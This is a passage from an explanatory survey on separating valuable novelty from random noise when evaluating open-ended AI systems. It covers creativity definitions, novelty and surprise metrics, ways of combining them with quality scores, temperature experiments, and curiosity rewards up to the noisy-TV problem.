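# Telling Meaningful Novelty from Noise in Open-Ended AI Behavior

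## What novelty, surprise, value and noise mean

An open-ended AI system works without a fixed list of right answers. Examples include programs that evolve new designs, agents that explore a game with no set goal, and language models that propose research ideas. People run these systems hoping to get something nobody has thought of, but many of the results are new because they are worthless, and someone has to separate them from the valuable ones. Psychologists and philosophers studied a version of this problem as "creativity" long before such systems existed, and computer scientists adopted much of their vocabulary.

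Suppose an engineer asks an AI system three times for a program that sorts a list of numbers. The first reply is a textbook method. The second is a string of 400 random characters. The third is a program whose design appears in no textbook or code library, and it correctly sorts every list the engineer tries, faster than the standard methods do. Nobody has produced the string or the new program before, but the engineer can be more confident of this for the string. The program might still turn up in an old thesis, whereas the chance that anyone has typed this string before is practically zero, because a keyboard's roughly 95 printable characters allow 95^400, or about 10^791, strings of that length.

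### The standard definition

Novelty means difference from a stated set of earlier work or behavior, the reference set. Novelty alone cannot identify the program that works, so definitions of creativity usually add a second condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), most psychologists who define the term count a product as creative if it is both new and valuable, though some write "useful", "effective" or "appropriate to the task at hand" instead of "valuable". *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* traces this pairing to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. It is now so common that researchers call it the standard definition, and the 2012 article of that name remains the most cited in one of the field's leading journals, according to Kim and Runco in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. They add that turning the definition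 into a scoring rule has proved difficult.

Theorists made value a condition of creativity, alongside novelty, to exclude nonsense. Immanuel Kant remarked in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense". In 1962 the psychologist Mednick gave the example of answering 7,363,474 when asked for 12 + 12, which is unusual but useless. *Creativity in AI*, a survey by Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), describes the value condition as a filter against the output of a truly random process.

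Value here means how well an output serves a stated purpose or standard, not whether it is morally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paisley Livingston requires only that a creative product be effective for its intended end, good or bad. This definition suits AI systems well. For example, a new way of breaking into a bank's computers is valuable both to a thief and to the security staff trying to find it first.

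### The case against value

Some philosophers and psychologists would drop the second condition. Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, point out that Kant's remark does not show that creativity requires value. If original nonsense is not creative, then creativity requires something besides originality, and they propose that this is imagination. Imagining always means imagining something, so a string with no content cannot come from the imagination. Their account therefore also excludes the 400 characters.

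Hills and Bird use ingenious failures to argue that creativity does not require value. Gottlob Frege tried to derive the truths of mathematics from logic, but his work turned out to contradict itself. Girolamo Saccheri made several attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate, all of which failed and were ignored by later mathematicians. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus and also believed that the surface of the Sun was cool and inhabited. Hills and Bird find it unrealistic to attribute the discovery to his creativity and the belief to some other trait, when the same powerful imagination produced both. Defenders of value can fall back on the philosopher Berys Gaut's view that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, as a method of torture may be good as torture. Hills and Bird reply that the inventor of a torture device may have been creative even if the device kills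 its victims too quickly to be good as torture.

The psychologist Robert Weisberg reached a similar conclusion because taste changes. Van Gogh died poor and unknown, while Ernest Meissonier, who won prizes every year at the Paris Salon, is now mainly of historical interest. If value is part of the definition, Van Gogh became creative and Meissonier ceased to be creative long after both had stopped painting. Weisberg therefore defines creativity as novelty produced on purpose. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* objects that anyone who deliberately writes a sentence about blind, purple-spotted hedgehogs in the Tower of London would then count as creative, which Weisberg accepts.

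The quarrel matters less for separating finds from noise than it seems to, because hardly anyone on either side wants to keep the random string. They disagree about cases like the clever hypothesis that turns out to be false, which an AI research assistant will produce many times. These hypotheses have no value if judged by their truth, but they need not be noise, if noise means variation that has no reusable structure and would not recur for the same reason. Sound reasoning from a mistaken premise will lead to the same hypothesis again, and a reader can learn from seeing where it went wrong.

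A valuable result can also come from pure accident. Ismayilzada and colleagues retell Gaut's example of someone who knocks over some paints while walking through a studio, and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original picture. A test of value would accept this picture and reject the instructive failure. Testing for value is still the best single filter against gibberish, but showing what a system can do requires separate evidence that it would produce the result again.

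### Surprise

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden says a creative idea or object must be new, surprising and valuable. She says an idea can surprise in three ways. It may be improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style of thinking in a way that nobody had noticed. Or it may seem impossible, because nobody could have thought of it until its creator changed the rules of the style.

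A random string is merely improbable. Boden compares chance combinations of ideas to marbles shaken in a bag, and says a computer could produce novel combinations "till Kingdom come". She argues that people keep a combination only if they can find some intelligible path between its parts. She cares little whether chance first put the parts together.

Surprise and novelty are different, though many researchers have treated them as the same. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) distinguish them by how an observer detects each one. The observer detects novelty by searching memory for an earlier encounter, and surprise by comparing an expectation with what actually happens. The observer is the person or model whose expectations define what counts as surprising.

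Each can occur without the other, as in a card game that Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis describe in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017). A player turns over cards one at a time and tries to predict the next. If every card so far has been different, the next unseen card is as novel as a card can be, and the player fully expects it. If an old card then comes back, it has no novelty and is a surprise. A generator of random strings behaves like the deck that never repeats. Each string is new, and after a dozen of them nobody expects anything else. (The exact characters remain improbable, so much depends on how one measures surprise; Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions.)

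The distinction also changes how a search behaves. Gravina and colleagues evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes. Novelty search rewarded behavior unlike anything in the current population or in an archive of past finds. Their own method, surprise search, used recent generations to predict where the population was heading and rewarded departures from that prediction, so it could return to places that novelty search would avoid as familiar. Across 60 generated mazes, surprise search found the way out more often than novelty search and was faster on average. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of people making sequences of decisions, found that they used surprise to adjust how quickly they learned and novelty to drive exploration.

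It is less certain whether people can report novelty and surprise separately. Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà (2023), in *The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation*, asked 43 listeners to rate unfinished pieces by a music-generating system on six-point scales. The average ratings for novelty (3.72) and surprise (3.86) did not differ significantly, while value was rated higher, at 4.12. The researchers concluded that value and novelty are enough for judging unfinished work. Similar averages are weak evidence that listeners heard novelty and surprise as one quality, since ratings on two scales can have the same average and still order the pieces differently. Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, expect computed measures to separate the two in finished music, where a piece can differ sharply from a reference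 collection and still be predictable from bar to bar. They have not yet tested their measures against human judgments, and they call the question open.

### Two coins

An observer can fail to predict something for two different reasons. For example, an observer might know that one coin is fair but not know whether, or how much, another is biased. Before the first toss, the observer gives heads a probability of one half on both coins, so either coin's first result is equally surprising.

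Suppose we toss each coin a hundred times and the conjurer's coin lands heads 70 times. If the observer began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of heads on its next toss is (70 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.70. The standard deviation of the observer's beliefs about the bias has shrunk from 0.29 to about 0.05. For the fair coin, the probability of heads is still 0.5, and more tosses won't change it.

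Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the source and remains however much data is collected. An observer who doesn't know the bias of the conjurer's coin faces both kinds. Watching more tosses is useful only for learning the bias, which helps the observer predict later tosses. Even an observer who knows that the coin lands heads seven times in ten cannot be sure of the next toss.

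Whether something counts as noise depends on what the observer knows. If a pseudorandom generator produced the 400 characters, someone who has the seed, the number that starts the generator, can predict every one of them, but to anyone else they are effectively random.

### Where noise enters an evaluation

Suppose a colleague of the engineer rates the new sorting program nine out of ten for originality. Chance had four ways into that nine.

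- The system's sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then usually draws one by lot. The same request under the same settings therefore brings different replies, as the engineer found. One complete attempt is a run, and a single run is a single draw.
- The environment. The program's speed depended on which lists it happened to meet and on what else the computer was doing. An agent in a game may face random starting positions and opponents.
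- The judge, meaning the person or language model that gives the score. Salamanca and colleagues hid two repeated pieces among their twenty. Three listeners, all with a lot of musical training, scored the same music more than three points apart, and the researchers discarded their answers. An evaluation with one judge and no repeats cannot detect such a listener. Untrained judges are no safer: Ismayilzada and colleagues report that non-experts often agree poorly with one another and, where they do agree, match experts badly.
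- The choice of which outputs to show. If a worthless output has one chance in twenty of striking a judge as brilliant, then twenty independent worthless outputs have a 64 percent chance of including at least one that does, and that one goes into the presentation. Choosing in this way turns the randomness from sampling, environment and judge into a bias, and the bias runs upward.

Repeating one step does not test the others. The engineer would need a second opinion from the colleague to check whether the colleague is consistent, and a hundred fresh runs to check whether the system could write such a program again. The engineer would also need to test the program on new lists and count the discarded replies accurately.

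### New compared with what, and surprising to whom

Even with noise under control, the claim that "nobody has produced this before" is incomplete until the engineer states where anyone looked. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if no one else is known to have had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but P-creative ideas are often not H-creative. Calculus would have been new to Newton even if Leibniz had invented it first. Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden thinks she deserves the credit unless an adult had steered the conversation and given her the parts of the comparison.

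That exception matters more for a language model than for the girl. The model's training data may well include *Macbeth*, so an output that is new to the engineer and absent from the engineer's code library can still derive from a page in the training set.

Novelty can also be judged against many reference sets that are larger than one mind's experience but smaller than all of history. Researchers often use the system's training data, which Salamanca and colleagues describe as a convenient choice. Rossignol and colleagues try to approximate what a group of listeners has heard. For 25-year-olds born in 2000, they would include all music released between 1950 and 2025, plus older classics. They also give an example of how much originality depends on the observer, in which a professional jazz musician will probably find an AI system's jazz unoriginal but may be much more impressed by its hip-hop.

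Stated in full, the engineer's claim would be that, as of a named date, no program in a named code library uses this design, and that a programmer who knows the standard methods did not expect it to work. If the old thesis turns up but was never in the library, the claim is still true, because it is narrower than "nobody has produced this before".

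## Novelty as distance from known work, and the need for a test of value

The engineer's claim that no program in a named library uses this design is either true or false, but researchers comparing thousands of outputs want a number. They usually get one by measuring each output's distance from a reference set. Four measures are common: distance to the nearest earlier items, difference in meaning, the share of word sequences that don't appear in a large corpus, and perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. Random output tends to score very high on all four, because only a small fraction of the ways to differ from everything in a library produce something that works.

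### Distance to the nearest neighbors

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, the method that rewards unfamiliar behavior in evolving robots, scores a new behavior by comparing it with the most similar earlier ones. Canaan, Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity*, describe the score as the average distance to the k nearest neighbors among the current population and an archive of past finds:

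novelty(x) = [d(x, m₁) + d(x, m₂) + … + d(x, mₖ)] / k

Here x is the new item, m₁ to mₖ are the k earlier items closest to it, and d is the distance measure the researcher has chosen. With k = 1, the score is the distance to the closest earlier item. A larger k keeps a single stray item from determining the score.

Canaan and colleagues give an example with four earlier points, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and a new one at (10, 100). The new point's three nearest neighbors are 91.3, 96.3 and 99.4 away, so with k = 3 its novelty is 95.7, which is large compared with the gaps between the earlier points. But the formula takes no account of patterns in the reference set. All five points lie on the curve y = x², so anyone who had spotted the curve would have predicted the fifth exactly.

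Random noise scores close to the maximum if the engineer measures the distance between two programs by counting the positions at which their characters differ. Each position in two random 400-character strings has a 1 in 95 chance of matching, so the strings match at about four positions and differ at about 396. Even after the engineer has stored 10,000 random strings, the next one still differs from its closest match in the archive at roughly 385 positions. Real programs score lower because they use spaces, brackets and common letters so often that even unrelated programs match at more positions by chance.

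The engineer could instead compare what the programs do, by counting the test lists on which two programs return different answers. Random strings aren't valid programs, so they all crash, and once the archive holds a few crashes, the next one has a novelty of zero. But the clever new program also scores zero, because it returns the same sorted lists as the textbook method. To give it credit, the engineer would have to compare how the programs sort, such as the order in which each one compares and moves the items. Even then, a program that shuffled its list at random would make different moves every time and score higher than the real invention.

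The choice of d therefore strongly affects what counts as novel. Canaan and colleagues note that novelty search beat goal-directed search on some deceptive problems, in which steps that look like progress lead to a dead end. If d compares only where a robot stops in a maze, random movement soon runs out of new places to reach. Text has no such limit, so the random-character "poem-generator" that Canaan and colleagues imagine would keep scoring high.

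### Distance between meanings

Counting mismatched characters treats a synonym as a complete change. Many researchers therefore compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or passages so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

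The best-known test built on this distance is the Divergent Association Task (DAT). Test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average distance across the 21 pairs formed by the first seven valid nouns, multiplied by 100. It compares the nouns only with one another, not with an outside reference set.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared language models' DAT scores with those of random nouns. They drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, and repeated this 500 times. They tested a range of models at several settings of randomness, and no model family beat the random nouns at any setting. Part of the random nouns' advantage in earlier work came from GloVe, the embeddings the test normally uses, which can inflate the scores of lists containing rare words. The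 researchers switched to embeddings that depend less on word frequency, and the random nouns still outscored the models. Most model families scored higher when told to maximize their DAT score.

In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a short algorithm that greedily picks words far apart in the embedding. It scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. The top-scoring language model, GPT-5.4, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. The words within each answer were far apart, but the answers were nearly the same.

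The DAT still has some value, since Schapiro and colleagues found that it predicted the models' creative-writing scores better than the other tests they tried. A measure on which noise can score highly may still rank systems sensibly as long as none of them is producing noise. It is unsafe to use as a target or to compare systems that differ in how random they are, and open-ended search does both.

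### Word sequences that no corpus contains

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram novelty is the fraction of a text's n-grams that never occur in a reference corpus, ideally the model's training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses runs of four, five and six words, because nearly every shorter run has occurred somewhere and hardly any longer one has. The Creativity Index is the share of a text's words that do not belong to any run of L or more words found in the corpus, averaged over a range of values of L.

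If novelty is measured by the share of word sequences that don't appear in a corpus, random words get almost the maximum score. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, searched a corpus of 4.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which can contain at most 4.2 trillion different five-word sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, such sequences, so five words picked at random have less than one chance in 70 billion of appearing in the corpus.

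A less obvious way to score well is to reword existing text. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a run of words missing from the corpus may closely paraphrase one that is in it. The measure detects only exact copying, so it gives little evidence of where an idea came from.

### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, a researcher takes the probability that a language model gave to each word that actually came next, multiplies the N probabilities together, and raises the result to the power −1/N:

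perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gives every word a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10, the same as choosing among ten equally likely words each time. For words drawn evenly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the perplexity is 50,000 if the model gives every word equal probability, and higher if it was trained to predict English. Sensible text has a much lower perplexity. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the film plots, practical solutions and research papers tested had average perplexities between about 7 and 14.

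Saakyan and colleagues take their probabilities directly from the corpus. For each word, they find the longest run of preceding words that appears in the corpus and calculate how often the word follows that run. Perplexity is higher for expressions that depart more from familiar runs, so it works as a graded form of n-gram novelty.

### What professional writers made of novel wording

Saakyan and colleagues then compared this score with the judgments of 26 professional writers. The writers read 100 passages of about 400 words each, half from stories in the *New Yorker* and half by OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models with public training data. Three writers read each passage and marked whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The writers gave 7,542 judgments on 2,514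 expressions.

Expressions with more novel wording were more likely to be judged creative, and the odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation of log perplexity. But about 91 percent of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative by any of the writers. That share is high partly because the writers called an expression novel in only 7 percent of their judgments, so most expressions would have failed at any level of perplexity. The errors in the other direction are more informative. About 24 percent of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, including "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer praised for its blunt honesty about a character.

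The meaning of a high score also depended on the source of the text. In the human passages, unusual wording made no difference to whether an expression fitted its context. In OLMo's passages, each extra standard deviation of log perplexity cut the odds of fitting by about 16 percent, and in OLMo-2's by about 38 percent. A follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, models from 2025, found an effect in the same direction but had only ten passages, too few to be conclusive. In one GPT-5 passage, a character "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The expression scored very high for n-gram novelty but did not fit the passage. A model may produce a phrase nobody has used before because it happened to sample an unlikely word, whereas a published author who writes one has usually thought about it.

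### Four measures on the same texts

If distance from known work were one quantity, different measures of it should roughly agree. Lu and colleagues tested this on three collections, each divided into more and less creative texts. They compared 150 human film plots with 150 by language models, 573 unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and 513 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference with 513 rejected papers of similar soundness and presentation. They used four measures, which were the Creativity Index, perplexity, a count of texts that contain a common grammatical pattern, and a language model's judgment.

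| Texts | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common pattern | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human film plots | 0.72 | 7.03 | 77.3% | 2.69 |
| Model-written film plots | 0.53 | 7.36 | 96.7% | 2.02 |
| Unconventional solutions | 0.76 | 13.98 | 38.7% | 3.02 |
| Conventional solutions | 0.75 | 14.11 | 31.9% | 2.60 |
| Accepted papers | 0.71 | 8.62 | 54.6% | 2.84 |
| Rejected papers | 0.71 | 8.50 | 63.2% | 2.85 |

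On the film plots, the human writers score clearly higher on the Creativity Index, while perplexity rates the models as slightly more original. On the practical solutions, the Creativity Index hardly separates the two groups, and the count of grammatical patterns makes the conventional solutions look more original. None of the perplexity differences means much, because perplexity varies far more within each group than between them. Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity mostly reflects fluency and that the Creativity Index mostly reflects varied vocabulary.

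Even the one clear success depends on which run lengths are counted. With a sample of one corpus and runs of exactly five words, the human plots score 0.48 on the Creativity Index and the models' plots score 0.26. Averaging over every length from five to eleven words raises the scores to 0.87 and 0.78, which shrinks the gap between the same plots by more than half.

Lu and colleagues also tried to measure the distance between ideas. They had a language model extract five core concepts from each text, then averaged the embedding distances between those concepts. The two kinds of practical solution both scored 0.402, and the rejected papers scored slightly higher than the accepted ones, though each group had only 30 texts.

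Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, since a rejected paper can be more original than an accepted one, and a person can write a dull film plot. When Lu and colleagues showed annotators pairs of texts and asked which was more creative, the annotators agreed with the labels 73 percent of the time. But Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result without relying on such labels. In *CreativityPrism*, they ran 17 language models through eight creative tasks, and the models' novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with their other scores. They report quality, novelty and diversity separately.

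### A minimum standard

Rewarding moderate novelty doesn't remove the need to judge quality. Canaan and colleagues describe a hump-shaped function, called a Wundt curve, that gives the highest reward to moderate novelty and little to either extreme. It excludes pure gibberish and exact copies, but not a page that is half copied and half gibberish, because that page is moderately novel.

A better repair is to require an output to meet a minimum standard before its novelty counts. The engineer can discard every program that fails to sort the test lists and rank only the rest by novelty. This removes the random string, however far it is from the library.

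Nakajima and colleagues built a threshold of this kind into their version of the DAT, the Conditional Divergent Association Task. The model receives a cue word and must give ten nouns that differ from one another but all relate to the cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nouns such as "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion". The researchers measured how close each noun was to the cue and used lists drawn without regard to the cue to set the minimum, so a real answer had to do better than noise. Smaller models generally scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less. The researchers hypothesize that training and alignment make models' answers more appropriate but less novel.

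Setting a threshold is harder when quality is a matter of judgment. For the film plots, Lu and colleagues required a score of at least four out of five from an AI judge for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots passed. People wrote all three, so the test had no false positives, but it also rejected the other 147 human plots. On the research papers, a similar rule was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

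A minimum bar for value also ignores differences in quality among the results that pass it. If the bar is sorting correctly, the program ranked most novel might be one that performs thousands of pointless random swaps and then runs the textbook method, because the swaps make its behavior so unusual.

### Combining novelty and quality

The alternative is to count quality throughout. Suppose gibberish scores 1.0 for novelty and 0 for quality, while a decent story scores 0.3 and 0.6. Which one ranks higher depends on how one combines the two scores, and on the judge.

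| Output | Novelty | Quality | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent story | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Gibberish with a careless judge | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the gibberish first, because its perfect novelty makes up for its complete lack of quality. The product and the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum) both rank it last, because a quality of zero makes both scores zero.

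The last row shows how much this protection depends on the judge. If the judge carelessly gives the gibberish 0.3 for quality, it comes first again under every rule. It overtakes the story once its quality score passes 0.18 under the product, or 0.25 under the harmonic mean. On a 1-to-5 scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one undeserved point adds 0.25. Because gibberish always gets the full novelty score, any increase in its quality score directly raises its total.

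Padmakumar and colleagues take the harmonic mean of novelty and quality. Novelty is the fraction of unseen n-grams, and quality is a rating from 1 to 5 by the language model GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In their checks, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62, while two human raters correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.78. GPT-4o can still spot some nonsense. When a model was asked for a poetic sentence ending in a rhyme for "remain" and wrote "Not proof enough such object", GPT-4o gave it a 1, the lowest rating.

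Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, multiply novelty by quality and credit this method to Padmakumar and colleagues, whose paper uses the harmonic mean instead. The two methods can rank outputs differently. An output that scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.28 for quality ranks slightly above one that scores 0.5 on both under the product (0.252 to 0.250), but below it under the harmonic mean (0.43 to 0.50). The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance between novelty and quality more heavily, which makes it the safer choice when unbalanced outputs may be noise.

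The order of combining and averaging the scores also matters. If a system produces gibberish half the time and copies famous poems the other half, its average novelty and average quality are both 0.5. Combining those averages gives a respectable score under either rule, even though every output scores zero on one of the two measures. Padmakumar and colleagues avoid this problem by combining the two scores for each output before averaging.

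### Scoring quality only on unusual cases

Wang and colleagues then use novelty to choose the test questions instead of awarding points for it. For each prompt in an existing benchmark, they compute the share of four-word sequences that do not occur in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They do the same for the answers, averaged over all the models, and combine the two numbers into one novelty score for the prompt. They then keep the most novel part of the benchmark, such as the top quarter, and compare the models' average quality on it.

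If a benchmark's total score is the average of novelty times quality, the same improvement in quality raises the total three times as much on a prompt with a novelty of 0.9 as on one with a novelty of 0.3. Quality on the unusual prompts therefore affects the total most, so ranking models by their quality on those prompts alone should often give a similar order.

A model cannot gain much by answering with gibberish under this scheme. All models get the same selected prompts, and one model's strange answers barely change an average taken over the study's 26 models. They do, however, lower that model's own quality score.

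Wang and colleagues checked the method against the creative-writing ranking on LM Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two models. They split 244 creative-writing prompts into five groups by novelty and ranked the models on each group. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement with LM Arena was between 0.06 and 0.15 in the three least novel groups, and 0.39 and 0.33 in the two most novel. They found a similar pattern with a set of difficult science questions not designed to test creativity. The link between novelty and agreement was much weaker when they compared whole writing benchmarks with one another.

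The evidence doesn't establish that the method isolates creativity. The website's creative-writing ranking closely follows its overall ranking, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so quality on unusual prompts may mainly reflect general ability. The method also still needs a judge of quality, and if a benchmark contained nonsensical prompts, the method would rank them among the most novel. Finally, it needs a list of prompts that every system answers. An agent that sets its own goals has no such list, and somebody still has to judge which of its unusual outputs are good.

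### Turning up the temperature

Many people raise a language model's temperature when they want more creative output. This makes temperature a useful test of all these measures, because the setting adds randomness and no new knowledge. The model gives each candidate word i a raw score zᵢ, and the temperature t controls how sharply the scores turn into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/t) / [exp(z₁/t) + exp(z₂/t) + … + exp(zₙ/t)]

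Raising the temperature, t, makes unlikely words more likely. Suppose one sensible word has a probability of 0.9 at t = 1, and 50,000 other words share the remaining 0.1 equally. Doubling the temperature replaces each probability with its square root and rescales them all so they add up to 1. The combined probability of the 50,000 other words rises from 10 percent to almost 99 percent.

Real models are less extreme, but the effect is similar. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens needed to cover 95 percent of the probability at each step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a temperature of 1.5, the count rose from about 1 to about 131. About 13 percentage points of probability also moved to tokens that had not looked plausible before the change.

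In the early experiments, raising the temperature increased novelty only slightly. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 write stories at seven temperatures from nearly 0 to 2, and asked 36 people to rate them on five-point scales. For each unit of temperature, novelty rose by about 0.3 points and difficulty in following the story rose by about 0.24. The raters agreed only moderately about novelty, so even this small gain is uncertain. The researchers also limited the model to its 50 most likely tokens at each step, because text quality otherwise deteriorates quickly at high temperatures, so they measured these weak effects with the worst of the noise already removed.

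Padmakumar and colleagues then ran OLMo-7B, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. These are their results for completing children's stories, with novelty measured on five-word sequences.

| Temperature | Quality | Unseen five-word runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.298 | 0.403 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.321 | 0.437 |
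| 1.0 | 0.766 | 0.374 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.478 | 0.459 |
| 2.0 | 0.284 | 0.549 | 0.302 |

Unseen wording rises all the way down the table, so that measure alone would favor the hottest setting, where quality is less than half of what it was at 1.0. The combined score rises and then falls, which the paper calls a "U-shaped" effect, though the curve is an inverted U. The temperature at which it peaks varies with the length of the word runs and the type of task. With four-word runs, the best temperature for the same stories is 1.5. For lines of poetry it is 1.5 on five-word runs, and for practical problem-solving it is around 0.75 to 1.0. The combined score is good at rejecting the worst noise but much less reliable for choosing the best setting.

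Newer experiments mostly agree that high temperatures reduce quality. Wang and colleagues tested models of seven to eight billion parameters from four families. At 1.5 times the normal temperature, novelty rose by 11 percent and quality fell by 15 percent; at twice the normal temperature, novelty rose by 36 percent and quality fell by 56 percent. Multiplying average novelty by average quality gives 0.23 at the normal temperature, 0.21 at 1.5 times and 0.14 at twice. This is only a rough check, since it combines the scores after averaging, but it suggests that if the product of novelty and quality has a peak for these models, it comes before 1.5 times the normal temperature.

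In chemistry, a program can check whether an output is valid, so this check doesn't need a doubtful judge. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, a 2026 study of LLaMA3-8B, raised the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5. The molecules became more varied throughout. The shares that were valid and that met the design constraint stayed fairly steady over a moderate range of temperatures, then dropped noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5.

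Not every study finds that raising the temperature does harm. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports no discernible link between temperature and what it calls convergent creativity. Nakajima and colleagues found that a higher temperature raised the DAT scores of some model families and lowered those of others. The molecule results suggest one way to reconcile these findings, since a modest increase in temperature can add variety before it does any visible harm. The tests with the clearest losses also used small models, so the leading systems may break down at a different temperature.

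Cutting off unlikely words has the reverse effect. Wang and colleagues tested min-p sampling, which in their setting removes any token less than 5 percent as likely as the most likely one. Quality on the unusual prompts rose by 18 percent but overall novelty fell by 16 percent, so min-p, like temperature, involves a tradeoff between quality and novelty.

Changing the model can improve both quality and novelty. When Padmakumar and colleagues replaced OLMo-7B with the version trained to follow instructions, keeping the temperature at 1.0, the quality of its lines of poetry rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and the share of unseen five-word runs rose from 0.41 to 0.71. They had only one such pair of models, and the poetry task closely resembled the instruction training. On practical problem-solving, quality rose from 0.46 to 0.62, but novelty rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. More randomness could have produced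 that gain in novelty, but it would not have also raised quality that much.

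## Surprise and learning progress

Raising the temperature makes a text harder to predict, and perplexity rises whether the cause is a new idea or a badly sampled word. Measuring how much an observer learns from the text might distinguish the two. Researchers who train agents to explore games and mazes have worked on such measures since 1990. Their agents earn reward for whatever the measure scores highly, so if it scores noise highly, the agents' behavior soon shows it.

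### Surprisal and prediction error

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to an event:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. An event with one chance in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with one chance in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word, so a perplexity of 8 means an average of 3 bits per word. For an observer who thinks all 95 characters are equally likely, the engineer's 400 random characters have a surprisal of about 2,628 bits, and so does every other string of that length.

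Surprisal does not measure learning. If the observer knows that a coin is fair, every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit, even though the observer learns nothing new about the coin.

Agents that see images rarely compute the probability of what they see, so their designers use prediction error instead. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The error is the distance between the prediction and what arrives, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write as:

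e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) = ‖θₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, and θₜ is the world model at that time. Jürgen Schmidhuber used this error as a reward in 1990. The reward leads the agent wherever the model predicts badly, which helps in games where points are so rare that an agent moving at random may never score. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) admits that the early work optimistically assumed the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

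### The noisy television

A television showing static breaks that assumption. Suppose each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, so the error is always 0.5. In an ordinary corridor, the error drops toward zero after a few visits. As the agent learns the rest of the building, the television's reward therefore grows relative to the reward elsewhere, and the agent ends up in front of it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

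A noisy screen affects a curious agent differently depending on whether it is always on or the agent can trigger it. An always-on screen stays in one place, and the agent's actions don't change the picture. Inverse dynamics feature curiosity (IDF) can therefore mostly ignore it. IDF trains a network to guess which action led from one image to the next, using features of the images, and rewards the agent only for errors in predicting those features. Static doesn't help the network guess the action, so the features mostly exclude it.

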